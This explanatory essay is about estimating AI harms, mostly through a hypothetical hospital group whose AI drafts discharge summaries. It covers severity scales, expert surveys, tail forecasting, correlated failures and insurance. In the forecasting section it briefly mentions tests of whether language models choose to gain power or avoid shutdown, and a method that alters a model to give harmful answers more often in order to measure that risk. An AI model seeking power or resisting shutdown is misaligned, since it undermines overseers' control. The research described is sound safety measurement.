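The group can narrow this range by testing its clinicians on planted omissions, as it would test an automated checker. Srivastava gives credit for human oversight only after such a test, at a realistic workload. He also warns against assuming that two checks fail independently. If one check misses 10% of errors and another misses 20%, 2% would get past both if the failures were independent, but as many as 10% could if the second check misses everything the first one misses. A pharmacist who works from the same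 outdated list as the clinician would add very little protection.

The least certain number is the 5% chance that a missed omission seriously injures someone. *REAMINAS*, a study of medication records in an emergency department, found that many discrepancies from admission remained in the discharge letter, some of them involving high-risk drugs. It notes that nobody has thoroughly investigated their clinical effects. These effects are hard to study because an injury may happen weeks later and in another hospital. Staff who find an omission also have to correct it, so they never learn what harm it would have caused.

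The group could trace patients from old summaries, but there would be few cases, and a year without serious injuries would not settle whether the true rate of serious injury is 5% or 1%. With 40 missed omissions a year, the chance of seeing no serious injury is 13% if the rate is 5% and 67% if it is 1%.

### Severity without a natural unit

Some harms are harder to count than serious injuries. For example, an AI-drafted clinical note might wrongly record that a patient misuses alcohol, and the clinician might sign it. The error causes no immediate physical injury, but it may spread to other records, and later doctors may take the patient's symptoms less seriously.

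The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives organisations a way to describe such harms. Assessors judge severity by scale, scope and reversibility, and also estimate probability. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, approved the methodology in February 2025 and added lists of risk factors in February 2026. Neither part is legally binding.

| Variable | Question | Serious bleed | False record of alcohol misuse |
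|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious is the harm? | It may disable or kill | Embarrassment, and possibly worse care |
| Scope | Whom does it affect, how many, and for how long? | Two patients a year, some for life | One patient per error, for as long as the entry survives |
| Reversibility | Can people return to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one? | Often impossible after a bleed into the brain | Partly, if somebody corrects every copy |
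| Probability | How likely is it? | Estimated above | Unknown until somebody counts such errors |

HUDERIA also takes into account which people would suffer more from the same harm. A patient who lives alone may take longer to get help with a bleed, and a patient with a history of mental illness may find it harder to get a false entry removed. Its examples of scope range from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to an identity system that affects more than 50 million people. The hospital group, with 100,000 summaries a year, would fall between the examples labelled "moderate" (10,000 job applicants) and "large" (1.2 million insured people).

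The Council of Europe does not specify how to combine the four variables. An organisation may use a formula, a grid or a set of rules, and may give weight both to grave harms that affect few people and to mild ones that affect many. This makes the method adaptable, but two hospitals could follow it faithfully and rank the same harms in opposite orders. To make their rankings comparable, they would have to agree on how to combine the variables before seeing the results.

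Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that numerical severity scores are frequently arbitrary, citing a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently. Their alternative needs only a ranking of severity. They adapt the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to measure how concentrated each kind of harm is at particular severity levels. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated in their incident data, and they recommend addressing these first.

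Like FMEA scores, a ranking by severity cannot be meaningfully multiplied. The hospital group also cannot use it to decide whether preventing two bleeds is worth another pharmacist's salary.

### Putting a price on harm

Economists compare different kinds of harm by giving them a common unit. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. If a bleed into the brain lowers a patient's health from 0.9 to 0.5 for ten years, the patient loses four QALYs.

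The main argument for putting a price on harm is that organisations do it anyway. If the hospital group refuses to spend £50,000 on a check that would prevent one serious injury, it has valued the injury at less than £50,000, whether or not anyone wrote that down. If the group states its price, it has to treat the next decision the same way, and outsiders can object to the figure. The group can also add up different kinds of harm and compare the total with the cost of a safeguard.

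Measuring harms in money or quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and adding them up can be unfair to some people. Richer people can pay more to avoid a risk, so valuing harm by willingness to pay favours them unless the same figure is used for everyone. QALYs count a year lived with a lasting disability as less than a full year, so they give less value to extending a disabled person's life. When everything is added up, minutes saved for thousands of clinicians can outweigh the death of a patient who gained nothing from the system.

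Srivastava rejects converting non-monetary harms into money so that they can be added to financial ones. Under his specification, no business benefit can justify an exception to an outright prohibition.

Putting a price on the bleeds seems reasonable, because hospitals already have to choose between treatments that prevent different illnesses. It is much harder to justify for the false record of alcohol misuse, where part of the harm is that the hospital treated the patient unfairly. Even for the bleeds, the board should see the number of injuries next to any sum of money, so that it can disagree with the price.

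### Asking 272 experts

When there is no data, organisations can ask experts in a structured way. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to sway the group, and it shows when experts disagree only because they read the question differently.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covers 24 risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

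Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

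The five risks with the highest average severity were as follows.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new safeguards (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

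Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With safeguards, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The 21.5% includes financial losses of $100 billion or more, so it is not the chance of a million deaths. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average. Individual experts differed more widely, especially on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. The 18 probabilities cannot be added together because one catastrophe could belong to several categories.

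The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues point out that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they use a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, which explains part of the gap.

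The severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues shows how hard it is to avoid putting a dollar value on lives. Its "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. Its "substantial" level starts at one casualty or $1 million. Taken literally, the scale values a person at a tenth as much in the largest disasters, and even the higher figure is well below the roughly $10 million that American government agencies use for a statistical life. Saeri and colleagues did not intend the scale to convert deaths into dollars, and they acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest that "authoritarian lock-in" may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Still, an expert who rated a financial risk "catastrophic" may have had a very different amount of harm in mind from one who gave a biological risk the same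 rating.

The study's percentages are more useful for comparing risks than for multiplying in a harm estimate. Dangerous capabilities and weapons rank near the top under either assumption about safeguards, so that finding depends less on the exact percentages.

### Models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and break the harm into factors, as the hospital calculation does. They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states:

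expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Exposure is the number of attackers times the number of attempts per attacker. An attack has several steps that must all work, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. The team measured harm only in dollars, leaving out deaths and psychological harm. This made the models comparable but omitted some of the worst consequences of an attack on a power station or a hospital.

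They first used crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports to estimate a baseline without useful AI, and an expert reviewed each model. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill.

Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and test task, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. After a workshop run by experienced forecasters, the experts answered again individually. A model with ten factors and five tasks per test needs 50 answers from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months.

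For the other eight risk models, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Claude also made estimates for the ransomware model, where they can be compared with the human experts' estimates. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these estimates together, the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher when calculated from the human estimates.

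The experts were an imperfect standard for comparison. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill. More oddly, the language model sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, even though the prompt stated that this AI could do everything the less capable one could.

The AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models, most of all for amateur phishing, and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suspect that the decrease is partly an artefact, because the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

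The hospital group could make the same mistake with its 5%. Suppose its own panel gives 5% as a best guess, 1% as the lowest plausible value and 30% as the highest. One standard formula, which Murray and colleagues use for quantities, estimates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. The result is 8.5%, which would raise the expected harm from 2 injuries a year to 3.4. If the panel had given a range of 3% to 7%, the average would have stayed at 5%. The group therefore needs to ask for the range and use it in the calculation, because the best guess alone can understate the harm.

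The cybercrime results are already dated because models have become much more capable since October 2025. The team's second setting, in which AI solves every task in both tests, is probably now the better guide, and the estimated damage was even higher in that setting. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, but they hope regulators will eventually set limits for AI companies in terms of expected harm.

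### False precision

Readers can reasonably distrust an estimate of two injuries a year when it depends on a 5% figure that nobody has measured. A board may mistake the "2" for a measurement, and a manager who wants the system approved could lower it by adjusting any of several uncertain numbers. On this view, giving a rating of "low" or "medium" would be more honest.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, which a word such as "medium" does not. An audit can also test the hospital group's estimate that 40 omissions a year will get past clinicians, but it could not contradict a register entry that says only "medium". If the audit finds 140, either the omission rate is above 0.2% or clinicians miss more than 20% of omissions, and the group can find out which.

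This reply works only if people see the range. If clinicians miss between 12% and 75% of omissions, and between 1% and 30% of the missed ones cause serious injury, the expected harm is between one injury every four years and 45 a year. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires both rates to be at their limits, but the board should know how much of the uncertainty comes from numbers the group could measure. The range can also be wrong, as the language model's narrow ranges show. Where a number is too uncertain to estimate, Srivastava would have the organisation record an upper limit or state that it has no estimate, since a blank in the register is too easy to read as zero.

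## Estimating the worst case

An expected harm of two serious injuries a year is an average over good and bad years. The board of the hypothetical hospital group also needs to know how bad a year could be, because it might accept two injuries a year but refuse to risk a dozen in two months. "Worst case" may mean the worst outcome people can imagine, the worst one worth planning for, or a statistic describing the bad end of a range of outcomes.

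People can describe the worst imaginable case without evidence. In the hospital group, it might be a year in which every patient whose blood-thinner dose changed went home with the old dose on the summary. Imagining such a case can help find failures that are missing from the list, but it can't help a board set a limit, because people can imagine an intolerable outcome for any system, including a hospital that uses no AI.

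National planners use a narrower idea, the reasonable worst case, which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. In an earlier description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario must be challenging but plausible, with enough detail and evidence for someone to assess it. Planners then estimate its impact and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because attackers' methods change faster.

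The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) points out that the scenario is not a forecast. The pandemic scenario in the national register assumes that half the population falls ill, but the guide says the real share could be higher or lower. AI fits awkwardly into this scheme because the government treats it as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years, and assesses it by a separate method. The register covers AI mainly through sudden events that it could make worse, such as cyberattacks.

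A tail figure, such as the average harm in the worst 1% of years, measures how severe the bad outcomes are. Banks call this "expected shortfall". If the hospital group's injuries happened independently, at an average of two a year, the worst 1% of years would average 6.6 injuries. Independence is a doubtful assumption for an AI system, and dropping it changes this figure a great deal.

| Meaning of "worst case" | What it requires | What it is good for |
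|---|---|---|
| Worst imaginable | Imagination and some knowledge of the system | Finding failures that nobody has listed |
| Reasonable worst case | A specific scenario and a rough likelihood | Planning the response and the fallback |
| Tail figure | A probability for every outcome, including rare ones | Comparing designs and setting numerical limits |

### What a test can rule out

Suppose the hospital group tests n AI-drafted summaries and finds no omitted dose changes. If the true omission rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The group can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

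If a test of 1,000 summaries finds no omissions, the true rate could therefore still be 0.3%. That would mean 300 omissions and three serious injuries a year, which is worse than the group's working assumption of 0.2% and two injuries. The group would need about 1,500 summaries without an omission to rule out a rate above 0.2%. It would need 300,000 clean summaries, or three years' output, to rule out a failure that happens more than once in 100,000.

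Now suppose the test of 1,000 summaries finds two omissions. The observed rate is the 0.2% that the group assumed, but the result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.72%. (This is a standard 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side and so is slightly stricter than the 3/n rule.) At 0.72%, the system would omit 720 dose changes a year, clinicians would miss 144 of them, and about seven patients would suffer a serious injury.

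The estimate of seven injuries a year uses the upper end of ordinary uncertainty for only one of the three rates in the calculation, so the worst case is still higher. If clinicians also missed 70% of omissions instead of 20%, there would be 25 injuries a year.

The calculation also assumes that the test summaries are independent and representative, which the Geneva summaries were not. The bound applies only to the version of the model the group tested, so it may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model.

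### Forecasting failures that a test has not shown

Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem on a much larger scale. Their test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. A model that passes a test of 1,000 queries without a failure could still fail on three million of every billion queries.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query will produce the behaviour in question. A language model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. An ordinary test records only a pass or a fail, whereas the elicitation probability also shows how likely each query that passed was to fail.

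For the hospital group, the "query" would be a patient's record. The group could have the system write 100 drafts from each test record and count how many omit the dose change. For one record, the system might omit the change from only one draft. For another, where the change appears only in a ward note, it might omit it from 60.

Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will go as the number of queries grows. They turn each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

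log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 queries, Jones and colleagues extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability. They expect a straight line because of extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. According to this theory, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is roughly straight.

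Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces that number by a third of its current value. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who saw only the test results might have dismissed the failure as negligible.

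If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The team tested this method on Claude models that are now several generations old. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests, the behaviour they forecast was giving dangerous information on request. They compared the forecasts with those from a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and estimates the extremes from it.

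| Dangerous-information tests | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure, in powers of ten (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The share of underestimates matters most for safety, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The log-normal method has a high share of underestimates because ordinary queries, which make up nearly all the data, determine the shape of its curve.

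The Gumbel-tail forecasts are better but far from precise. They were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the truth, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, which suggests that the largest relative errors occurred where both the forecast and the true probability were tiny.

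Jones and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts were more accurate there, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

The larger limitation is that the method assumes real queries will come from the same mix as the test queries. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The team also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, and a developer would often need to forecast well beyond that. I would treat a forecast of trouble as a good reason to investigate, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence.

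For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, because sampling enough answers to catch every harmful variant would have cost too much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that cost with a technique called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives unsafe answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration:

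estimated probability = average of (P(answer) in the original ÷ P(answer) in the copy), counting safe answers as zero

If the copy gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as a hundredth of a failure. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

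Angell and colleagues also show that testing a model once per request can greatly understate how many requests it will eventually answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it answered each one once, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per request. Qwen2.5 7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached only 64% after 10,000 attempts, a difference between the models that a one-answer test would have missed.

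The team also had another model rephrase each request in 25 ordinary ways, without any trickery, and some estimates changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Qwen, the probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45%. A hospital group should expect similar variation with medical records, where one ward may write out a dose change that another abbreviates.

Estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests accurately predicted the worst results among the other 70%. But the team split the requests at random, so most requests in the second group closely resembled some in the first. This made the test easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

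The technique also requires access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital could use it with an open model that it runs itself, as in the Geneva study, but not with a rented closed model. The hospital would still need a reliable way to recognise failures, and language models are poor at detecting omissions.

### Errors that arrive together

A software update that changes how an AI system reads medication lists can cause the same error on every ward on the same morning, whereas one tired clinician forgetting a dose change doesn't affect how clinicians on other wards work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about office staff. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, but no single update changes how all of them think at once.

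The hospital group can turn this into a reasonable worst case. Suppose an update raises the omission rate to 3%, clinicians miss half of the omissions, and nobody notices the increase for eight weeks.

| Over eight weeks | As expected | After the bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 15,400 | 15,400 |
| Omitted dose changes | 31 (0.2%) | 462 (3%) |
| Omissions that clinicians miss | 6 (20%) | 231 (50%) |
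| Serious injuries (5% of those missed) | 0.3 | About 12 |

The omission rate is 15 times as high and the share that clinicians miss is two and a half times as high, so the harm is nearly 40 times as great. The group can check whether a 3% omission rate is plausible by counting the patients whose blood-thinner dose changes, because the rate cannot exceed the share of summaries written for those patients. The estimate also assumes that the problem goes undetected for eight weeks. An audit that caught it after two would reduce the toll to about three injuries.

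It is reasonable for a worst-case estimate to assume that the system and the clinicians get worse at the same time, because the same update could cause both. For instance, an update might remove the heading "Changes to medicines" from the draft, so that the model leaves out more changes and the clinician no longer has a prompt to look for them. If each had a 1-in-20 chance of happening in a given year, the chance of both would be only 1 in 400 if they were independent, but close to 1 in 20 if the same update caused both.

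A board that looked only at average harm would barely notice this risk. If injuries were independent and averaged two a year, the group would see 12 or more in a single year about once in 700,000 years. If a bad update like this one also happened once in 20 years, the yearly average would rise only from 2 to about 2.6, but the average of the worst 1% of years would rise from 6.6 to about 18.

The same error can also reach many organisations at once. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of business deployments depend on models from three providers. If 50 hospital groups of this size used the same model and received the same bad update, they could have nearly 600 serious injuries between them, and each group would at first see only its own cases.

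The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a precedent from ordinary software. A faulty update from the security company disabled computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues put the losses at tens of billions of dollars in the United States alone. The UK government has since drawn on lessons from the outage in adding "digital resilience failure" to its national register.

### What insurers expect at the upper end

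Insurers have a financial reason to think about worst-case AI failures, but their usual methods depend on losses being independent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on criteria from the 1980s for whether a risk is insurable. Losses should occur at random, their probability and severity should be possible to assess, and the largest possible loss should be limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists another common criterion, a large number of independent customers.

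Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospital groups, each with a 1% chance a year of a £1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about £10 million a year and rarely more than £20 million. If every claim depends on one shared model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer has to hold far more money in reserve and charge customers for doing so.

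A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when rare, enormous losses account for much of the total. Trout and colleagues explain that, if the tail is heavy enough, an insurer can no longer protect itself by taking on more customers, because each new policy increases the possible catastrophic loss by more than its premium adds to the money available to cover it.

AI incidents appear to be getting rarer relative to use, while the worst ones are getting more serious. By one estimate, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, because each year recorded incidents doubled while use grew more than fourfold. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were bringing wrongful-death cases.

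The evidence for both trends is weak. Trout and colleagues call their incident data too noisy for strong conclusions. The largest loss on record also cannot fall, and it would tend to rise as use grows even if each use were no more dangerous than before. They argue more convincingly that organisations are giving AI agents more consequential work, so a single mistake can do more damage.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion, and would look to governments and purpose-built funds to cover these. They estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the United States about $150 billion and the COVID-19 pandemic $20 trillion. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several others work for insurers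 or brokers, which would all gain from a larger insurance market. This might make them too optimistic about what insurers can cover, so their pessimism about the largest losses is more credible.

Insurance can therefore be missing where the losses would be greatest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that insurers who are free to exclude catastrophic AI risks will almost certainly do so. A hospital board or AI developer with an insurance policy should check what the policy excludes before treating it as evidence that someone has assessed the worst case.

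An underwriter has to think of a catastrophe before pricing it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Many of the possible harms from the most advanced AI may still be in the third group, so nobody can give them a probability. By contrast, doctors testing a new drug usually know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it.

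Under one proposal, a team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each, repeating the process as knowledge improves. American terrorism insurance already works partly like this. The government has sent insurers a scenario of a fictional attack at a named street corner in Atlanta and asked them to estimate its cost. Keeping the two teams separate matters because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

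Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from a random number of events:

total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from event N

In the simplest version, events happen independently and at a constant rate. The hospital group could use this version only if it counted the bad update as one event with 12 injuries. Counting 12 separate events would repeat the mistake of assuming that the injuries were independent.

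There is some evidence that specialists can estimate how often rare disasters will happen from little data. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers once estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which a later study found roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 years. This is a single success, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

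### Does worst-case reasoning forbid everything?

The best-known objection to worst-case reasoning comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) criticises the strong version of the precautionary principle. Under that version, anyone whose activity creates a possible risk has to prove that the activity is safe. Sunstein argues that the principle gives no direction, because regulating an activity and leaving it alone both create risks, so a person who applied the principle consistently could do neither. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* contrasts the strong version with a weaker one, which escapes some of this criticism.

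The objection applies to the hospital group. If the group rejects the AI system because a bad update could injure 12 patients, clinicians go back to writing 100,000 summaries by hand, which also has a worst case. A winter staff shortage could leave thousands of patients without a summary for weeks, and some of their family doctors would keep prescribing the old dose.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. Such a rule gives firms a clear reason to research product risks they may otherwise prefer not to know about. This is a good argument for making the supplier test its drafting system. It doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because nobody has to prove that handwritten summaries are safe, and a rule that examines only the new system can keep a worse existing practice in place.

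Other defenders limit when the principle applies. Hopster, a philosopher writing about climate change, would use it only for threats that are realistic possibilities and only where cost–benefit analysis cannot give an answer. This excludes the worst imaginable case, but people can still disagree about what is realistic, just as risk planners can about what is plausible.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) discusses a version restricted to catastrophes, which goes back to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. He borrowed John Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The conditions are that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, that they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

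The hospital group does not meet these conditions, because it can measure its omission rate and test its clinicians, and it cares about the system's benefits. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone cause a mass-casualty attack comes closer, since it may have no reliable estimate of the probability of an attack and the outcome would be unacceptable. The dispute is then mostly about the gains, because people who expect the model to speed up medical research will not agree that they care little about the benefits lost through caution.

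Sunstein has moved some way towards his critics. In *'We simply do not know'*, he discusses Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. He distinguishes it from ignorance, in which they cannot even say what kinds of harm to expect. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, notes that Sunstein generally considers maximin a poor guide to public policy but finds it useful under Knightian uncertainty. Kolt wants AI regulators to give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. But he accepts that neither action nor inaction is safe by default, citing pandemic lockdowns that reduced access to health care.

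Some cautious rules also consider what is lost by not acting. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, lists minimax regret among them. A person following this rule compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and chooses the option with the smallest gap. Under this rule, rejecting a useful system can cause as much regret as accepting a dangerous one.

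Another way to avoid the problem is to plan for what is possible. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2014) quotes the philosopher Gregor Betz, who argues that people who cannot predict probabilities may still know that some events are possible and others are not. Knowing that something is possible is rarely enough to justify a ban, but it can be enough to justify preparing for it. The UK government already plans this way when it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services. The hospital group can start recording which model version drafted each summary without first estimating how likely a bad update is. With that record, it could find the patients behind those 231 missed omissions by rechecking eight weeks of summaries instead of a whole year's.

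## Measuring the promised benefit

The invented hospital group still needs a baseline for its expected two serious injuries a year. Suppose it audits its old summaries and finds that 0.06% went out without a change to the blood-thinner dose. If 5% of those omissions led to a serious injury, as the group assumes for the AI system, the baseline is:

100,000 summaries × 0.06% × 5% = 3 serious injuries a year

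The AI system would then prevent one serious injury a year and save clinicians 10 minutes per summary, or about 16,700 hours a year. The board will have to decide whether it may weigh hours saved against injuries, but it should first check that both figures are right.

The estimate of one injury prevented is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If clinicians missed 30% of the omissions in AI drafts instead of 20%, the AI system would cause three injuries a year and prevent none.

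The 10 minutes must be the time saved after subtracting the time the clinician spends checking the draft. Clinicians who skim the drafts save more time but miss more omissions, so the group can't take its time saving from a ward where clinicians skimmed and its miss rate from a test where they read carefully.

Boards often examine benefits less closely than harms, even though the benefit figures usually come from whoever sells or sponsors the system. Suppliers also tend to report what is easy to measure, such as accuracy or time saved, because finding out whether patients did better takes longer and costs more.

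### Grades of evidence

The hospital group could get evidence of benefit in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the group would do | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor claim | Read the supplier's results from other hospitals | Whether they hold for its own patients |
| Retrospective test | Have the system draft summaries for past patients | How clinicians would check and use the drafts |
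| Silent running | Produce drafts for current patients without showing them to clinicians | The same, though the records are now live and incomplete |
| Staged pilot | Introduce the system on a few wards, then on more | Whether something else on those wards explains the result |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients get an AI-drafted summary | Whether the result holds elsewhere or after an update |

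The ranking assumes that each study is large enough, which is difficult to achieve when injuries are rare. A trial would need about 3.9 million summaries in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from three injuries per 100,000 summaries to two, by the usual statistical standard. The hospital group would take nearly 80 years to write enough summaries for both arms. If the trial instead counted the omissions that clinicians missed (60 against 40 per 100,000), it would need about 200,000 summaries in each arm, or four years' output for both.

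A short pilot with a few hundred summaries might be enough to measure the time saved but could show almost nothing about injuries. A board could easily take the pilot's success as evidence about both.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has some of the best evidence of benefit from AI, because a large trial also measured the harms that could have cancelled it out. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the trial's software sorted scans by risk. One radiologist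 read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's findings to help them.

The detection and workload figures below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the rest from Gommers and colleagues.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
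| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | Baseline |

Specificity was the same in both groups, so the AI group did not find more cancers simply by raising more false alarms. Having one radiologist read most scans saved work but could have led to missed cancers, which would have appeared later, between screenings. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group could have at most 20% more of these. It had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20% but did not establish a decrease.

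It is less clear how much the additional detection helped the women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding them leads to needless treatment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* discusses this as a harm of screening. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. The rest of the additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, or never.

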